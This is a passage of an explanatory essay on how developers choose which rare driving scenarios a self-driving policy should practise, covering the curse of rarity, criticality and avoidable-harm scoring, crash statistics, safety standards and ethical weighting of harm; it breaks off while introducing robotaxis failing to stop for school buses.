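# Choosing which driving scenarios to practise when a self-driving system cannot be trained on them all

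## Why can a driving system not practise every situation?

A self-driving system controls a vehicle through sensors, computers and software, with nobody steering. Its central part is the driving policy, the rule that maps what the vehicle perceives to what it does, such as how hard to brake or how far to turn the wheel. In many current systems, the policy is machine-learned from examples that developers choose. Developers count these examples in scenarios, which are short stretches of driving with a particular road, particular other road users behaving in a particular way, and conditions such as light and weather. A cyclist swinging out from behind a parked van on a wet evening is a different scenario from the same cyclist doing so on a dry morning.

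There are far more scenarios on the road than any system can practise, so developers have to choose. The scenarios most useful for learning to drive safely also hardly ever occur, and their rarity hurts learning even when a developer has plenty of data.

### How a policy learns

In imitation learning, developers record an expert driver and train the policy to reproduce the expert's actions from the same observations. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) explains that this training reduces the policy's error in the states the expert visited, but once the policy drives, its own small errors carry the car into states the expert never demonstrated, where the errors can compound. A good driver seldom drifts half a metre towards the kerb, for example, so the recordings hold few examples from which the policy could learn to recover.

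In reinforcement learning, the policy learns without copying an expert. It drives in a simulator, receives rewards (such as for progress along the route) and penalties (such as for a collision), and shifts towards the actions that earned higher rewards. It can learn from its own mistakes, including ones that nobody would permit on a public road. *PerlAD* (2026) identifies two problems with simulators that render images: the images differ from those of real cameras, and rendering them takes heavy computation. Its method instead uses recorded data to build a simulation of positions and paths, without images. On Bench2Drive, a benchmark in which the policy's actions affect what happens next, it scored 10.29% above the previous reinforcement-learning method of its type. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that imitation still dominates and that reinforcement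 learning is most useful as a complement, for interaction with other road users and for recovery from the policy's own errors.

Someone has to choose which recorded drives the system learns from in imitation learning, or which situations the simulator sets up in reinforcement learning.

### From one sentence to ten billion cases

Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, proposed describing scenarios at three levels, and *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) still takes these levels as its starting point. A functional scenario is a sentence in ordinary language, such as "a car follows a truck in the right lane of a two-lane motorway, in a curve". A logical scenario expresses this as measurable quantities, each with a range. In this example, these are the lane widths, the radius of the curve and the position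 of each vehicle along the lane, with the condition that the truck is ahead. A logical scenario may also state how often each value occurs in reality. A concrete scenario fixes a single value for every quantity, and only concrete scenarios can be run in a simulator or on a test track.

A continuous range contains infinitely many values, so developers divide it into steps. If a logical scenario has ten parameters and each takes ten values, there are 10^10 concrete scenarios. At ten seconds each, driving through all of them once would take roughly 3,200 years. Simulators can run many drives at once, so that total alone does not rule out practising them all. The bigger problem is growth, because an eleventh parameter would multiply the total by ten. Ten parameters is also a modest number, since Menzel and colleagues remark that a truck alone could need parameters for its dimensions, weight and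 engine power.

The mathematician Richard Bellman named this kind of growth the curse of dimensionality. As the number of variables rises, the space of possibilities expands so fast that any fixed amount of data becomes sparse in it. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, quantify this for a function of d variables that is known only to change no faster than some fixed rate. Approximating the function to within an error ε takes on the order of (1/ε)^d evaluations on a grid. For ten variables and an error of 0.1, that is again 10^10 evaluations, and halving the error multiplies the number by 1,024.

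Even this estimate assumes that a slight change in a parameter changes the outcome only slightly, so that one result also holds for nearby values. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2020) note in *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* that testers often take this for granted. The assumption is hard to defend for the whole vehicle, because perception software that relies on machine learning can misclassify an object after a minor change in its input. Every grid also leaves gaps, and a rare, dangerous combination may fall in one of them. *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) cites work by Mori and colleagues in which a grid missed scenarios more critical than any it contained.

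Developers can narrow the problem by restricting where and when the vehicle operates, for instance to certain streets in fair weather. These limits are called the operational design domain. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021) reviewed 86 papers in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* and call this restriction the most common approach for highly automated vehicles. But they regard the number of scenarios as "virtually infinite" and think covering even a single domain presents the same difficulty.

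A grid of scenarios also covers only the parameters that somebody has thought of. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they mean to, and go. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round. Any good training set will include people, poles and signs, but it may well lack this combination, and a grid over speeds and distances will never generate it. Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years, doubts that developers can cover all such cases by collecting data.

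### Training, testing and the mileage argument

Training changes the policy, whereas testing measures how well it drives without changing it. Much of the literature on scenarios grew out of testing. Menzel and colleagues wrote with an automotive safety standard in mind, and Neurohr and colleagues aim to produce test cases, which are scenarios with criteria for passing or failing them.

A test meant to estimate a crash rate must draw scenarios from the natural distribution, meaning as often as they occur in ordinary driving, or correct for the difference. A policy that fails in half of a set of hand-picked emergencies might still crash very rarely on the road, because such emergencies are uncommon. Training doesn't have to produce a crash rate, so it can over-represent some scenarios if that results in a policy that drives better.

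Methods pass freely between training and testing, since both need rare and dangerous scenarios. A policy could also train on the failures that testers find, and *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) names both training and validation as uses for simulated critical scenarios. But once a policy has trained on a scenario, its success there is weaker evidence about how it will handle scenarios it has never encountered.

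The best-known figures on rarity come from the testing side. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, asked how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. If a vehicle has a probability F of a failure in any given mile, its chance of completing n miles without one is (1 − F)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than F, the vehicle must drive so far without failure that a vehicle with rate F would have had only a 5% chance of doing the same:

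n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F)

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show that its fatality rate is no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A real fleet will have some deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a fatality rate of this size to within 20% takes about 8.8 billion miles, in which about 96 deaths would be expected. Showing that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, takes about 11 billion miles.

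They converted the miles into years by imagining 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, which gave 12.5 years for the first figure, 400 for the second and about 500 for the third. The estimates in years are now more dated than those in miles. On the same schedule, 3,000 cars would finish the first task in five months, though the second would still take 13 years, and a new version of the software would raise the question again. The human benchmark has hardly changed and is still roughly one death per 100 million miles. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026), from the US road-safety agency, projects 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025, down from 1.38 in 2021, and 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026.

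Kalra and Paddock asked what it would take to prove a policy safe, and a policy could in principle become safe long before anyone could prove it. But the rates they used also give an idea of how rarely a policy would meet the worst events if it practised situations in their natural proportions. At those human rates, it would encounter a reported crash about once in 530,000 miles and a death about once in 92 million. Koopman compares severe crashes to winning lottery tickets in reverse. Someone who studied a million tickets to learn how the lottery pays out would probably find no grand prize, and so would miss the outcome that matters most. There are also a great many kinds of rare event. Each is unlikely to appear in the data, but together they pose a risk that developers cannot ignore. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) states that training on naturalistic scenarios alone often fails to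 expose the policy to safety-critical events at all.

Learning gets harder as a driving system improves, because a policy that becomes ten times safer encounters a tenth as many of the events that could teach it to be safer still. Liu and Feng mention demands that autonomous vehicles be 2 to 100 times safer than human drivers. At 100 times safer, the fatality rate would be about 10^-10 per mile.

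### The curse of rarity

Transport engineers Henry Liu and Shuo Feng argue that more data is not enough, because a policy learns badly from rare events even when the data contain a fair number of them. They call this problem the curse of rarity. Both the 2022 preprint and the journal version, *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024), contain a short theorem that shows why it happens.

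Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, written θ, to raise the average of some score over the data. The score comes from the reward in reinforcement learning, and from how closely the policy matches the expert in imitation learning. At each step, the training program takes a batch of n samples and computes each sample's gradient, which is the direction in which a small change in θ would most improve the score on that sample. It then averages the n gradients and moves θ in that direction. If the samples follow the natural distribution, the average is correct in the long run, but any single batch gives only a noisy estimate. The variance of the estimate measures this noise.

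Now divide all possible samples into normal events A and critical events B, and let ρ be the share of critical ones. Let Y stand for one component of a sample's gradient and μ for its true average. Liu and Feng suppose that normal events contribute nothing to μ. An individual normal event may still push the parameters one way or the other, as long as the pushes cancel on average. There are then two ways to estimate μ from the same n samples:

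- Average everything: μ₁ = (1/n) Σ Yᵢ
- Set the normal events to zero and keep the critical ones: μ₂ = (1/n) Σ Yᵢ · 1_B(Xᵢ), where 1_B(Xᵢ) equals 1 if sample Xᵢ is critical and 0 if it is not

Both divide by the full n, and both give μ on average. They differ in noise. Writing E for the average over the natural distribution,

n · Var(μ₁) = E[Y²] − μ²

n · Var(μ₂) = E[Y² · 1_B] − μ²

The second variance can never exceed the first, because it leaves out the squared pushes of the normal events. To find out how much smaller it is, Liu and Feng add an assumption: the size of a gradient has nothing to do with whether the event is critical. In symbols, E[Y² · 1_B] = ρ · E[Y²]. It follows that

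n · Var(μ₂) = ρ · E[Y²] − μ² ≤ ρ · (E[Y²] − μ²) = ρ · n · Var(μ₁)

and therefore

Var(μ₁) / Var(μ₂) ≥ 1/ρ

The 2024 version expresses the same bound as 10^r, where r = −log₁₀ ρ is the "rarity" of the critical events. For the preprint's example value of ρ = 10^-6, r is 6 and the ratio is at least a million. The variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so a developer who averages everything needs at least a million times as many samples to match the precision of the filtered estimate.

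A toy case shows where the noise comes from. Suppose every critical event pushes a parameter by +1, and every normal event pushes it by +1 or −1 with equal chance. Among 10^8 samples, about 100 are critical, and their pushes sum to +100. The normal pushes cancel on average, but in any one sample of this size they typically leave a remainder of around 10,000 in either direction. The noise is therefore about a hundred times larger than the signal from the critical events. If the normal pushes are set to zero, the same hundred critical events give the gradient to within about 10%. Without that step, the same precision takes about 10^14 samples. Training on small batches does not help, because with 10,000 samples per batch, 99 batches in 100 contain no critical event.

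Perception software faces a similar imbalance. Liu and Feng report that methods for rebalancing rare and common classes of object work for ratios up to about 10^3, but the ratio in safety-critical perception often exceeds 10^6.

### How far the theorem reaches

The factor of 1/ρ depends on the independence assumption, which is most plausible at the start of training, when a network's parameters are random and it does about as badly on an empty road as in an emergency. Liu and Feng make the same point and add that they need the assumption mainly to keep the analysis simple. The assumption looks doubtful later in training, because a policy that has mastered ordinary driving has little left to correct there, so the gradients from normal events shrink while those from emergencies stay large. If normal gradients are a hundredth the size of critical ones, the ratio for ρ = 10^-6 drops from a million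 to about a hundred. If they are a thousandth the size, it drops to about two. The factor of a million is therefore best read as a description of early training, and the penalty could be far smaller for a competent policy. The filtered estimate would still need 10^8 natural samples to collect its hundred critical events, because filtering removes noise but does not supply new emergencies.

The assumption that normal events contribute nothing is at least as doubtful. Liu and Feng illustrate it with a task from safety testing, where the network being trained controls the surrounding traffic and learns to provoke the car under test. Uneventful driving teaches the network nothing about provoking the car, so the assumption holds, and their earlier method, dense reinforcement learning, takes advantage of this by concentrating on the critical states. A policy that is learning to drive, however,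 needs uneventful driving to learn to hold a lane and keep a steady speed. If the developer discards that material from the outset, the filtered average no longer points towards the best overall policy. The theorem strongly supports giving critical events more weight once the policy has learned the basics, but it gives much less support to training on critical events alone.

Filtering also cannot recover events that nobody recorded. Liu and Feng argue that the essential problem is rarity, whether or not the distribution is long-tailed. That is right for the noise in the gradient. But Koopman is concerned that thousands of kinds of event may each turn up once or never, and for that problem the number of kinds in the tail does matter.

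Liu and Feng warn against putting only crashes in B. Critical events have to include near-misses too, because to lower the crash rate, the gradient has to reflect what goes right as well as what goes wrong. Suppose a pedestrian steps out and the policy sometimes brakes at once and sometimes half a second late. A training set of crashes alone contains mostly the late braking, with a penalty on every sample, so the policy gets little evidence about what would have worked. Near-misses supply that evidence by showing almost the same situation with a slightly different action and no collision.

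*ScenePilot* (2026) trains a network to predict risk from moment to moment. Collisions are rare in normal traffic, so the method trains a second policy to create hazardous encounters, rewarding it for near-misses and borderline interactions while keeping the traffic meaningful. The data come from eight scenarios of 50,000 simulation steps each.

A drive that ends in a crash may still be ordinary until another road user does something dangerous. Liu and Feng would count those ordinary seconds as normal events, since that part of the drive may hold no information about how to avoid the collision. The start of the critical part depends on what the policy is supposed to achieve, and Liu and Feng offer no general rule for finding it.

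## What makes one driving scenario more important than another?

Liu and Feng's theorem supports giving critical events extra weight, but it does not rank them against one another. A developer with a fixed amount of simulator time still has to decide whether a child running into the road deserves more practice than a car drifting over the centre line. To decide this systematically, the developer needs an importance score, which is any number that determines how often the policy practises a scenario. The score could measure any of at least six things, each of which leaves out something that matters.

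Frequency is how often a scenario occurs, per mile or per hour of driving. If scenarios were scored on frequency alone, nearly all the practice would go to uneventful driving. Severity is how much harm follows if the vehicle fails. A score based on severity alone would rank a collapsing bridge above a child at a crossing, even though the system will probably never encounter a collapsing bridge.

Difficulty can mean the policy's chance of failure or the complexity of the scene. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the measures in use and found no accepted definition of complexity. Some researchers count the tasks a driver has to perform, while others calculate how unpredictable the surrounding traffic is. In either sense, a tight parking space can be very difficult even though a mistake there might only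 scratch the paint.

De Gelder and colleagues suggest that a scenario should count as novel only if it is both rare and unlike those already known. Comparing two scenarios' parameters is an easy way to check whether they are alike, but it does not show whether they challenge the vehicle in different ways. For example, a procession of vintage tractors is novel, but a policy that already follows slow vehicles well has little to learn from it.

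A scenario's value for learning is how much the policy would improve by practising it. Regret and learnability are attempts to estimate this. Value for learning is the measure closest to the purpose of training, but it changes whenever the policy does, and it does not reflect harm unless the developer includes harm in the reward.

The remaining candidate is criticality, or how close a scenario comes to a collision. It has the most developed mathematics of the six.

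### Time to collision

The most common measure of criticality is time to collision, which *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces to work by Hayward in 1972. Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2021), in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, define it for two road users at time t as

TTC(t) = the smallest s ≥ 0 for which d(p₁(t + s), p₂(t + s)) = 0

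Here p₁ and p₂ are the predicted positions of the two road users and d is the distance between them. If the predicted paths never bring them together, the time to collision is infinite.

When one car follows another and both hold their speed, the time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed. If a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 30 metres behind one travelling at 10, the time to collision is three seconds. The rear car has less time than that to react, because it keeps closing the gap while it brakes. If it can brake at 5 metres per second squared, it closes 10 metres while slowing to match the car ahead, so it must start braking within two seconds.

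A score for a whole scenario has to combine these moment-by-moment values. The developer could take the lowest one, or add up the time spent below a threshold. Under the second method, with a threshold of three seconds, a car that spends two seconds at a time to collision of one second gets the same score as a car that spends two seconds at a time to collision of two seconds. Westhofen and colleagues also describe a version that adds up the shortfall below the threshold over time, which gives the first car a score of 4 and the second a score of 2.

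Time to collision works well for cars following one another but badly at junctions. If a program treats vehicles as points, it predicts no collision between two cars that cross the same spot half a second apart, so the time to collision stays infinite throughout the near-miss. Modelling the vehicles' real outlines helps, but Westhofen and colleagues still advise against relying on this measure alone at urban junctions.

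Time to collision also doesn't measure harm. A car creeping at 1 metre per second towards a bumper 1 metre away has a time to collision of one second, and so does a car doing 30 metres per second towards a parked lorry 30 metres away. If the cars have the same mass, the second has 900 times the kinetic energy. Some measures correct for this, such as the Crash Index, which multiplies a modified time to collision by a severity estimate based on speed. De Gelder and colleagues separate criticality, the urgency of a conflict, from severity, the impact if nobody avoids it. They conclude that no general measure of criticality yet exists for all scenarios.

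Scoring recorded drives this way can also overlook hazards that the policy might fail to handle, because a careful driver who spots a hazard early and slows down leaves a recording with low criticality.

### Expected harm and avoidable harm

Frequency, difficulty and severity can be combined into a single quantity. If f is how often a scenario occurs, p is the policy's chance of failing in it and H is the average harm per failure, then

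expected harm = f × p × H

This is the harm the scenario will cause if the policy stays as it is. Training can only remove part of it, because some situations defeat any driver. If p_now is the current chance of failure and p_best is the lowest chance that a better policy could achieve in the same vehicle, then

avoidable harm = f × (p_now − p_best) × H

The figures in the following table are invented. Harm is measured in deaths, with each injury counted as a fraction of a death (choosing the fractions is partly a moral decision). The last two columns give totals per billion miles.

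| Scenario (invented figures) | Events per million miles | Failure chance now | Best achievable failure chance | Harm per failure | Expected harm | Avoidable harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary braking ahead | 5,000 | 10^-6 | 5×10^-7 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Parking scrape | 50 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Child stepping out | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.3 | 3 | 2.25 |
| Wrong-way driver | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.5 | 15 | 1.5 |

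The table lists the scenarios from most to least frequent, starting with ordinary braking and ending with the wrong-way driver. Ranking them by expected harm reverses that order. In a billion miles, the policy meets 20 wrong-way drivers and fails with 10 of them, resulting in 15 deaths, or 83% of the expected harm in the table. But the best achievable policy would still fail with nine, so only 1.5 of the 15 deaths are avoidable. The child steps out 500 times in the same distance, and better driving would cut the failures from 10 to 2.5. Ranking by avoidable harm therefore puts the child first, the wrong-way driver second, the parking scrape third and ordinary braking last.

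Avoidable harm is the best of these three rankings for deciding what to practise, because training on unavoidable crashes saves nobody. A similar idea appears in United Nations Regulation 157, which De Gelder and colleagues cite as requiring an automated system to avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. One method, which they attribute to Nakamura and colleagues, treats a scenario as foreseeable if its parameters fall within the range that holds 99% of their distribution. Such a cut-off depends only on frequency, so it can exclude a rare scenario however much harm that scenario would do.

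A policy may still need to practise a scenario that has a low score. Ordinary braking comes last because the policy is already very good at it. If training on emergencies eroded that skill and the failure chance rose from one in a million to one in ten thousand, braking would cause 5 deaths per billion miles, more than all the avoidable harm in the table. Developers therefore have to keep some ordinary driving in the training set to preserve what the policy has already learned.

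Avoidable harm also leaves out how much practice the improvement takes. If the policy needed 10,000 hours of practice to reach its best with the child but only 1,000 with the wrong-way driver, each hour on the wrong-way driver would prevent almost seven times as much harm. Nobody knows p_best in advance, either. If the best policy would fail with 42.5% of wrong-way drivers instead of 45%, the two scenarios would have equal avoidable harm.

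### What the crash records show

The ranking of real crash types also depends on the measure used. *Pre-Crash Scenario Typology for Crash Avoidance Research* (Najm, Smith and Yanagisawa, 2007), a report for NHTSA, sorted about 5.9 million crashes that American police reported in 2004 into 37 types, based on what the vehicles were doing just beforehand. Each crash involved at least one light vehicle, such as a car, van or pickup. The report ranked the types separately by number of crashes, economic cost and functional years lost, which are the years of life lost to deaths plus the years of normal functioning lost to injuries.

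| Type of crash | Crashes | Functional years lost | Rank by crashes | Rank by cost | Rank by years lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead stopped | 975,000 | 240,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Loss of control* | 529,000 | 478,000 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Vehicle ahead slowing | 428,000 | 100,000 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| Leaving the road* | 334,000 | 270,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Animal* | 305,000 | 24,000 | 7 | 16 | 24 |
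| Oncoming vehicle* | 124,000 | 206,000 | 15 | 7 | 4 |
| Pedestrian* | 39,000 | 144,000 | 27 | 12 | 6 |

*Only crashes in which the vehicle had not just been turning, changing lanes or making a similar manoeuvre.

Pedestrian crashes rise from 27th place to 6th, while animal crashes fall from 7th to 24th. The average pedestrian crash in the table led to the loss of 3.7 functional years, and the average animal crash 0.08.

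Cost and years lost also rank crashes differently, because they give injuries different weights. A death costs slightly less than a critical injury ($977,208 against $1,096,161), since the figure covers items such as medical bills and lost productivity but not pain or the loss of life itself. A death counts for more than a critical injury in years lost (42.7 against 33.1). The two measures differ most on minor injuries, with about 93 equal to one death by cost and 610 by years lost. A type of crash that causes many minor injuries therefore tends to rank lower by years lost than by cost.

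These rankings come close to expected harm, but they reflect the failures of human drivers, so a developer could not simply copy them into a training plan. Najm and colleagues found speeding and younger drivers over-represented in the loss-of-control crashes that rank first in two of the three lists. A policy that keeps to a safe speed on wet roads might have far less to learn from those scenarios than their rank suggests. The data also omit crashes that nobody reported to the police, and they don't show which crashes a better driver could have avoided.

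The types are also broad enough to hide large differences. Yanagisawa classified crashes from 2011 and 2012 in which the front of a light vehicle struck a pedestrian and the driver took no avoiding action. Vehicles turning left across a pedestrian's path made up 29.4% of these crashes but 4% of the fatal ones. Vehicles going straight and hitting someone walking along the road made up 14% of the crashes and 28% of the fatal ones. A single score for pedestrian crashes would give both scenarios the same priority.

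In *Statistics of Light-Vehicle Pre-Crash Scenarios Based on 2011–2015 National Crash Data*, Swanson, Foderaro and colleagues (2019) later revised the set to 36 scenarios in nine groups, which account for 94% of fatal light-vehicle crashes and 89% of all police-reported ones.

### How standards grade risk

Car makers already have formal ways of grading risk, though their purpose is to decide how much engineering effort a danger requires, and none of them was designed for allocating practice. The oldest of the three main standards is ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which deals with harm from malfunctions. Engineers list hazardous events, each combining a malfunction with a driving situation, and give each event three grades:

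- Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries.
- Exposure, the probability of being in that driving situation, runs from E0, "incredible", to E4, high probability.
- Controllability, the ability of an average driver to avoid the harm, runs from C0, controllable in general, to C3, difficult or impossible to control.

*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that the sum of the grades determines a safety level. The maximum sum, 10, gives level D, which has the strictest requirements. Sums of 9, 8 and 7 give levels C, B and A. Events with lower sums need only ordinary quality management, and *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) notes that engineers set no safety goal for them.

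Suppose the brakes fail in a way that is likely to kill someone and that no driver could control. In everyday traffic, this failure is graded S3 for severity, E4 for exposure and C3 for controllability, which gives level D. In a situation with exposure E1, the same failure gets level A. De Gelder and colleagues report that neighbouring exposure classes from E1 to E4 differ by a factor of ten, so a thousandfold drop in exposure lowers the level by three steps. Adding grades on such a scale resembles multiplying the underlying quantities, so the method is a rough version of the expected-harm formula. The sum leaves out the probability of the malfunction because the level determines how thoroughly engineers must guard against it.

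The grades lose a lot of detail. S3 is the top severity grade, so a crash that kills one person gets the same grade as one that kills ten. Controllability also makes little sense when nobody is driving, because it measures what an average driver could do. If engineers responded by giving every event C3, only severity and exposure would distinguish events. Engineers also usually judge each hazard on its own. Koopman and Widen (*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2024) point out that ISO 26262 does not explicitly require engineers to work out the vehicle's total risk, whereas UL 4600, a later standard for autonomous vehicles, strongly recommends adding the risks up.

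Exposure is hard to grade by simple rules. *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark for hazard analysis with language models, includes a rule-based method for comparison. It assigns the top severity grade whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved, and it starts exposure at E4 on urban roads and highways and at E3 in car parks. These rules capture exposure poorly, probably because almost every situation on a road starts with the same grade.

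A car can also cause harm when nothing has malfunctioned, for instance because its camera cannot make out a pedestrian against a low sun. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers such cases and divides scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Koopman and Widen describe the aim as shrinking the unknown hazardous area until no unreasonable risk remains. However, *Risk Management Core* (2023) observes that ISO 21448 mostly refers back to ISO 26262 for evaluating risk.

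As the four areas show, every importance score is limited to scenarios that somebody has already identified. Developers therefore have to reserve part of the budget for finding new hazards, even though the search has no f, p or H of its own.

The newest of the three standards, ISO 34505, comes closest to addressing which scenarios to choose. Published in June 2025, it sets out a method for evaluating test scenarios by criteria such as frequency, criticality and complexity (ISO, 2025). Its scope, as reproduced by BSI, the British standards body, also includes coverage and the optimisation of prioritised sets of test cases. It applies to systems at Level 3 and above, which drive themselves under at least some conditions. Because the standard is about testing, the policy would not necessarily learn much from a scenario that ranks highly under its criteria.

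### Where the formula is weak

The product f × p × H is only as accurate as its factors, and for the rarest scenarios the frequency f may be little more than a guess. In the invented table, a wrong-way driver appears once in 50 million miles. Suppose a fleet drives that far and meets none. The observed frequency is zero, so the formula gives the scenario no practice. But the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true frequency is below about 0.06 per million miles, three times the figure in the table. At 0.06, the wrong-way driver would account for twice as much avoidable harm as the child.

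Real data sets can be much smaller than that. De Gelder and colleagues mention a data set covering 6,000 kilometres of public-road driving, which researchers have used to estimate how often types of scenario occur. At the invented rates, it would contain about 19 cases of ordinary braking and have roughly a 1 in 540 chance of containing a child stepping out.

Estimates of how often conditions occur together can also be wrong. Estimating the joint distribution of many parameters takes a lot of data, so researchers often assume that the parameters are independent. If a wet road and sudden braking ahead each occur in one case in 100, independence implies that they coincide in one case in 10,000. But if sudden braking happens mostly on wet roads, the true figure could be close to one in 100.

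How often a scenario occurs also depends on who is driving. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) describes earlier work by de Gelder and colleagues that multiplied expected exposure, severity and controllability. They took exposure from experienced human drivers on a prescribed route and estimated the other two factors in simulation. The 2023 paper objects that exposure depends on the driving system, and Zhang and colleagues warn that human data may not reflect the situations an automated vehicle encounters. For example, other drivers may cut in more often if the automated vehicle leaves long gaps.

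Even a perfectly measured frequency depends on how broadly the developer defines the scenario. If a developer splits ordinary braking into a thousand versions by speed and distance, each version will be a thousand times rarer and get a thousandth of the score. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) handles this by using two numbers, the exposure of the general type and the probability of each concrete case within it. A developer can then rank the types by total avoidable harm and divide practice within each type separately, although the types still need to be of comparable breadth.

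The formula also treats failures as if they happened one at a time. Human drivers rarely all make the same mistake on the same evening, but a fleet running a single policy can. Koopman and Widen describe numerous mass strandings of robotaxis, including one attributed to a mobile network overloaded by a nearby concert. They ask what would happen if an earthquake caused a similar failure. Five hundred cars blocking the roads together after an earthquake could keep ambulances from reaching the injured, so each failure would do much more harm than if the same cars each blocked a lane on a different day.

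A developer can deal with this by scoring the fleet-wide event as a separate scenario, with its own frequency and total harm. Events per mile is the wrong unit for that frequency, because doubling the fleet does not double the number of earthquakes, though it may well double the number of blocked roads. The frequency will also be very uncertain, because there are few past cases to estimate it from.

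Severity estimates can also be unreliable. For collisions, *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes a method that uses crash statistics to convert the change in velocity during the impact into a range of injuries. The injury records behind such statistics can be poor. Najm and colleagues had to rely on codes assigned by police officers without medical training, which they call imprecise and inconsistent between states. They converted these codes to a medical scale using factors derived from data for 1982 to 1986. According to those factors, 49% of the injuries that police had coded as incapacitating were minor. Much smaller errors can change a ranking. If a failure with the child caused 0.2 deaths on average instead of 0.3, the child and the wrong-way driver would tie on avoidable harm.

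The estimate leaves out some harms. Koopman and Widen write that San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work, none of which was definitively shown to have injured anyone. A car that stops whenever it is unsure may cause few collisions but still delay a fire engine. ISO 26262 defines harm as physical injury or damage to persons, while UL 4600 covers a wider range of losses, including damage to property and the environment.

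Developers can rely less on a single figure for harm by setting a separate limit for each level of severity. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* sets a maximum rate, per hour of use, at which any general type of scenario may cause events of a given severity or worse. *STEAM & MoSAFE* gives a similar example, with a maximum crash rate for each severity class. With such limits, a developer does not have to decide how many broken legs equal a death, but will need some other rule when two scenarios exceed their limits and there is time to practise only one.

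## How can ethical consequence be counted in the choice?

A developer who sets a limit for each level of severity must still decide whose injuries to prevent first when there isn't time to practise everything. Any severity figure already depends on decisions of this kind, and crash data can't show which decision is right. The invented four-scenario table measures harm in deaths, so it counts a child's death and a pensioner's equally. If the developer instead measured years of life lost, with 70 years for the child and 10 for the pensioner, the child's death would count seven times as much.

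### Whose harm counts for more

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which Germany's transport minister set up, published 20 relevant rules. When an accident is unavoidable, a vehicle must not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also must not offset victims against one another, although programming that reduces the number of injuries in general "may be justifiable". Human life comes before animals and property. People who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who don't.

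Most of these rules concern what a vehicle does in a crash, which is a different decision from what it should practise. Extra practice with children at the kerb doesn't pick a victim in any particular crash, but over a billion miles it makes some people safer instead of others who could have benefited from the same simulator time, so the developer needs a reason for it. The rule about uninvolved people suggests one. Passengers accept some risk in exchange for their trip, while a person on the pavement gets nothing from it. A weight for everyone outside the vehicle would follow this reasoning without distinguishing by age, whereas a weight for children alone would be harder to reconcile with the commission's rules.

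The commission also wants vehicles to pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. An expert group of the European Commission similarly recommended in 2020 that automated vehicles help correct inequalities in vulnerability between road users. Geisslinger and colleagues turned such principles into terms that a computer can use to compare possible paths for the car. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, list five: total risk, protection of the worst-off person, equal treatment, responsibility for the danger, and a bound on the risk to any individual. Regional guidelines determine how much each one counts.

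In the four-scenario table, the child scenario already ranks first on avoidable harm, so giving extra weight to people outside the vehicle doesn't change which scenario comes first. The weight matters when scores are close. If the child and wrong-way driver scenarios were tied at 2.25 avoidable deaths per billion miles, a weight of 1.5 for people outside the vehicle would raise the child scenario's score to about 3.4 and put it first.

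A moral weight for pedestrians can easily count their fragility twice, because a good estimate of severity already reflects that they suffer worse injuries than drivers in the same collision. Li and Okhrin use a harm formula from Geisslinger and colleagues that depends on each party's effective collision speed, which depends on the two masses. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a stationary 75-kilogram pedestrian at 10 metres per second, the effective speed is 9.5 metres per second for the pedestrian and less than 0.5 for the car. An additional moral weight needs a justification other than fragility, such as that the pedestrian never agreed to the risk.

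Moral weights can also enter a system without being labelled as moral. Li and Okhrin treat all road users equally when they calculate ethical cost, but their separate reward for good driving deducts 10 points for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. The extra five points could reflect worse injuries or greater moral concern, and the policy learns the same behaviour either way.

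### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

Severity is hardest to score when a car hurts nobody but breaks a rule that protects people. Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped for a school bus displaying its stop signals. From September 2025, robotaxis from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, repeatedly failed to do so in Austin, and similar cases occurred in Atlanta.

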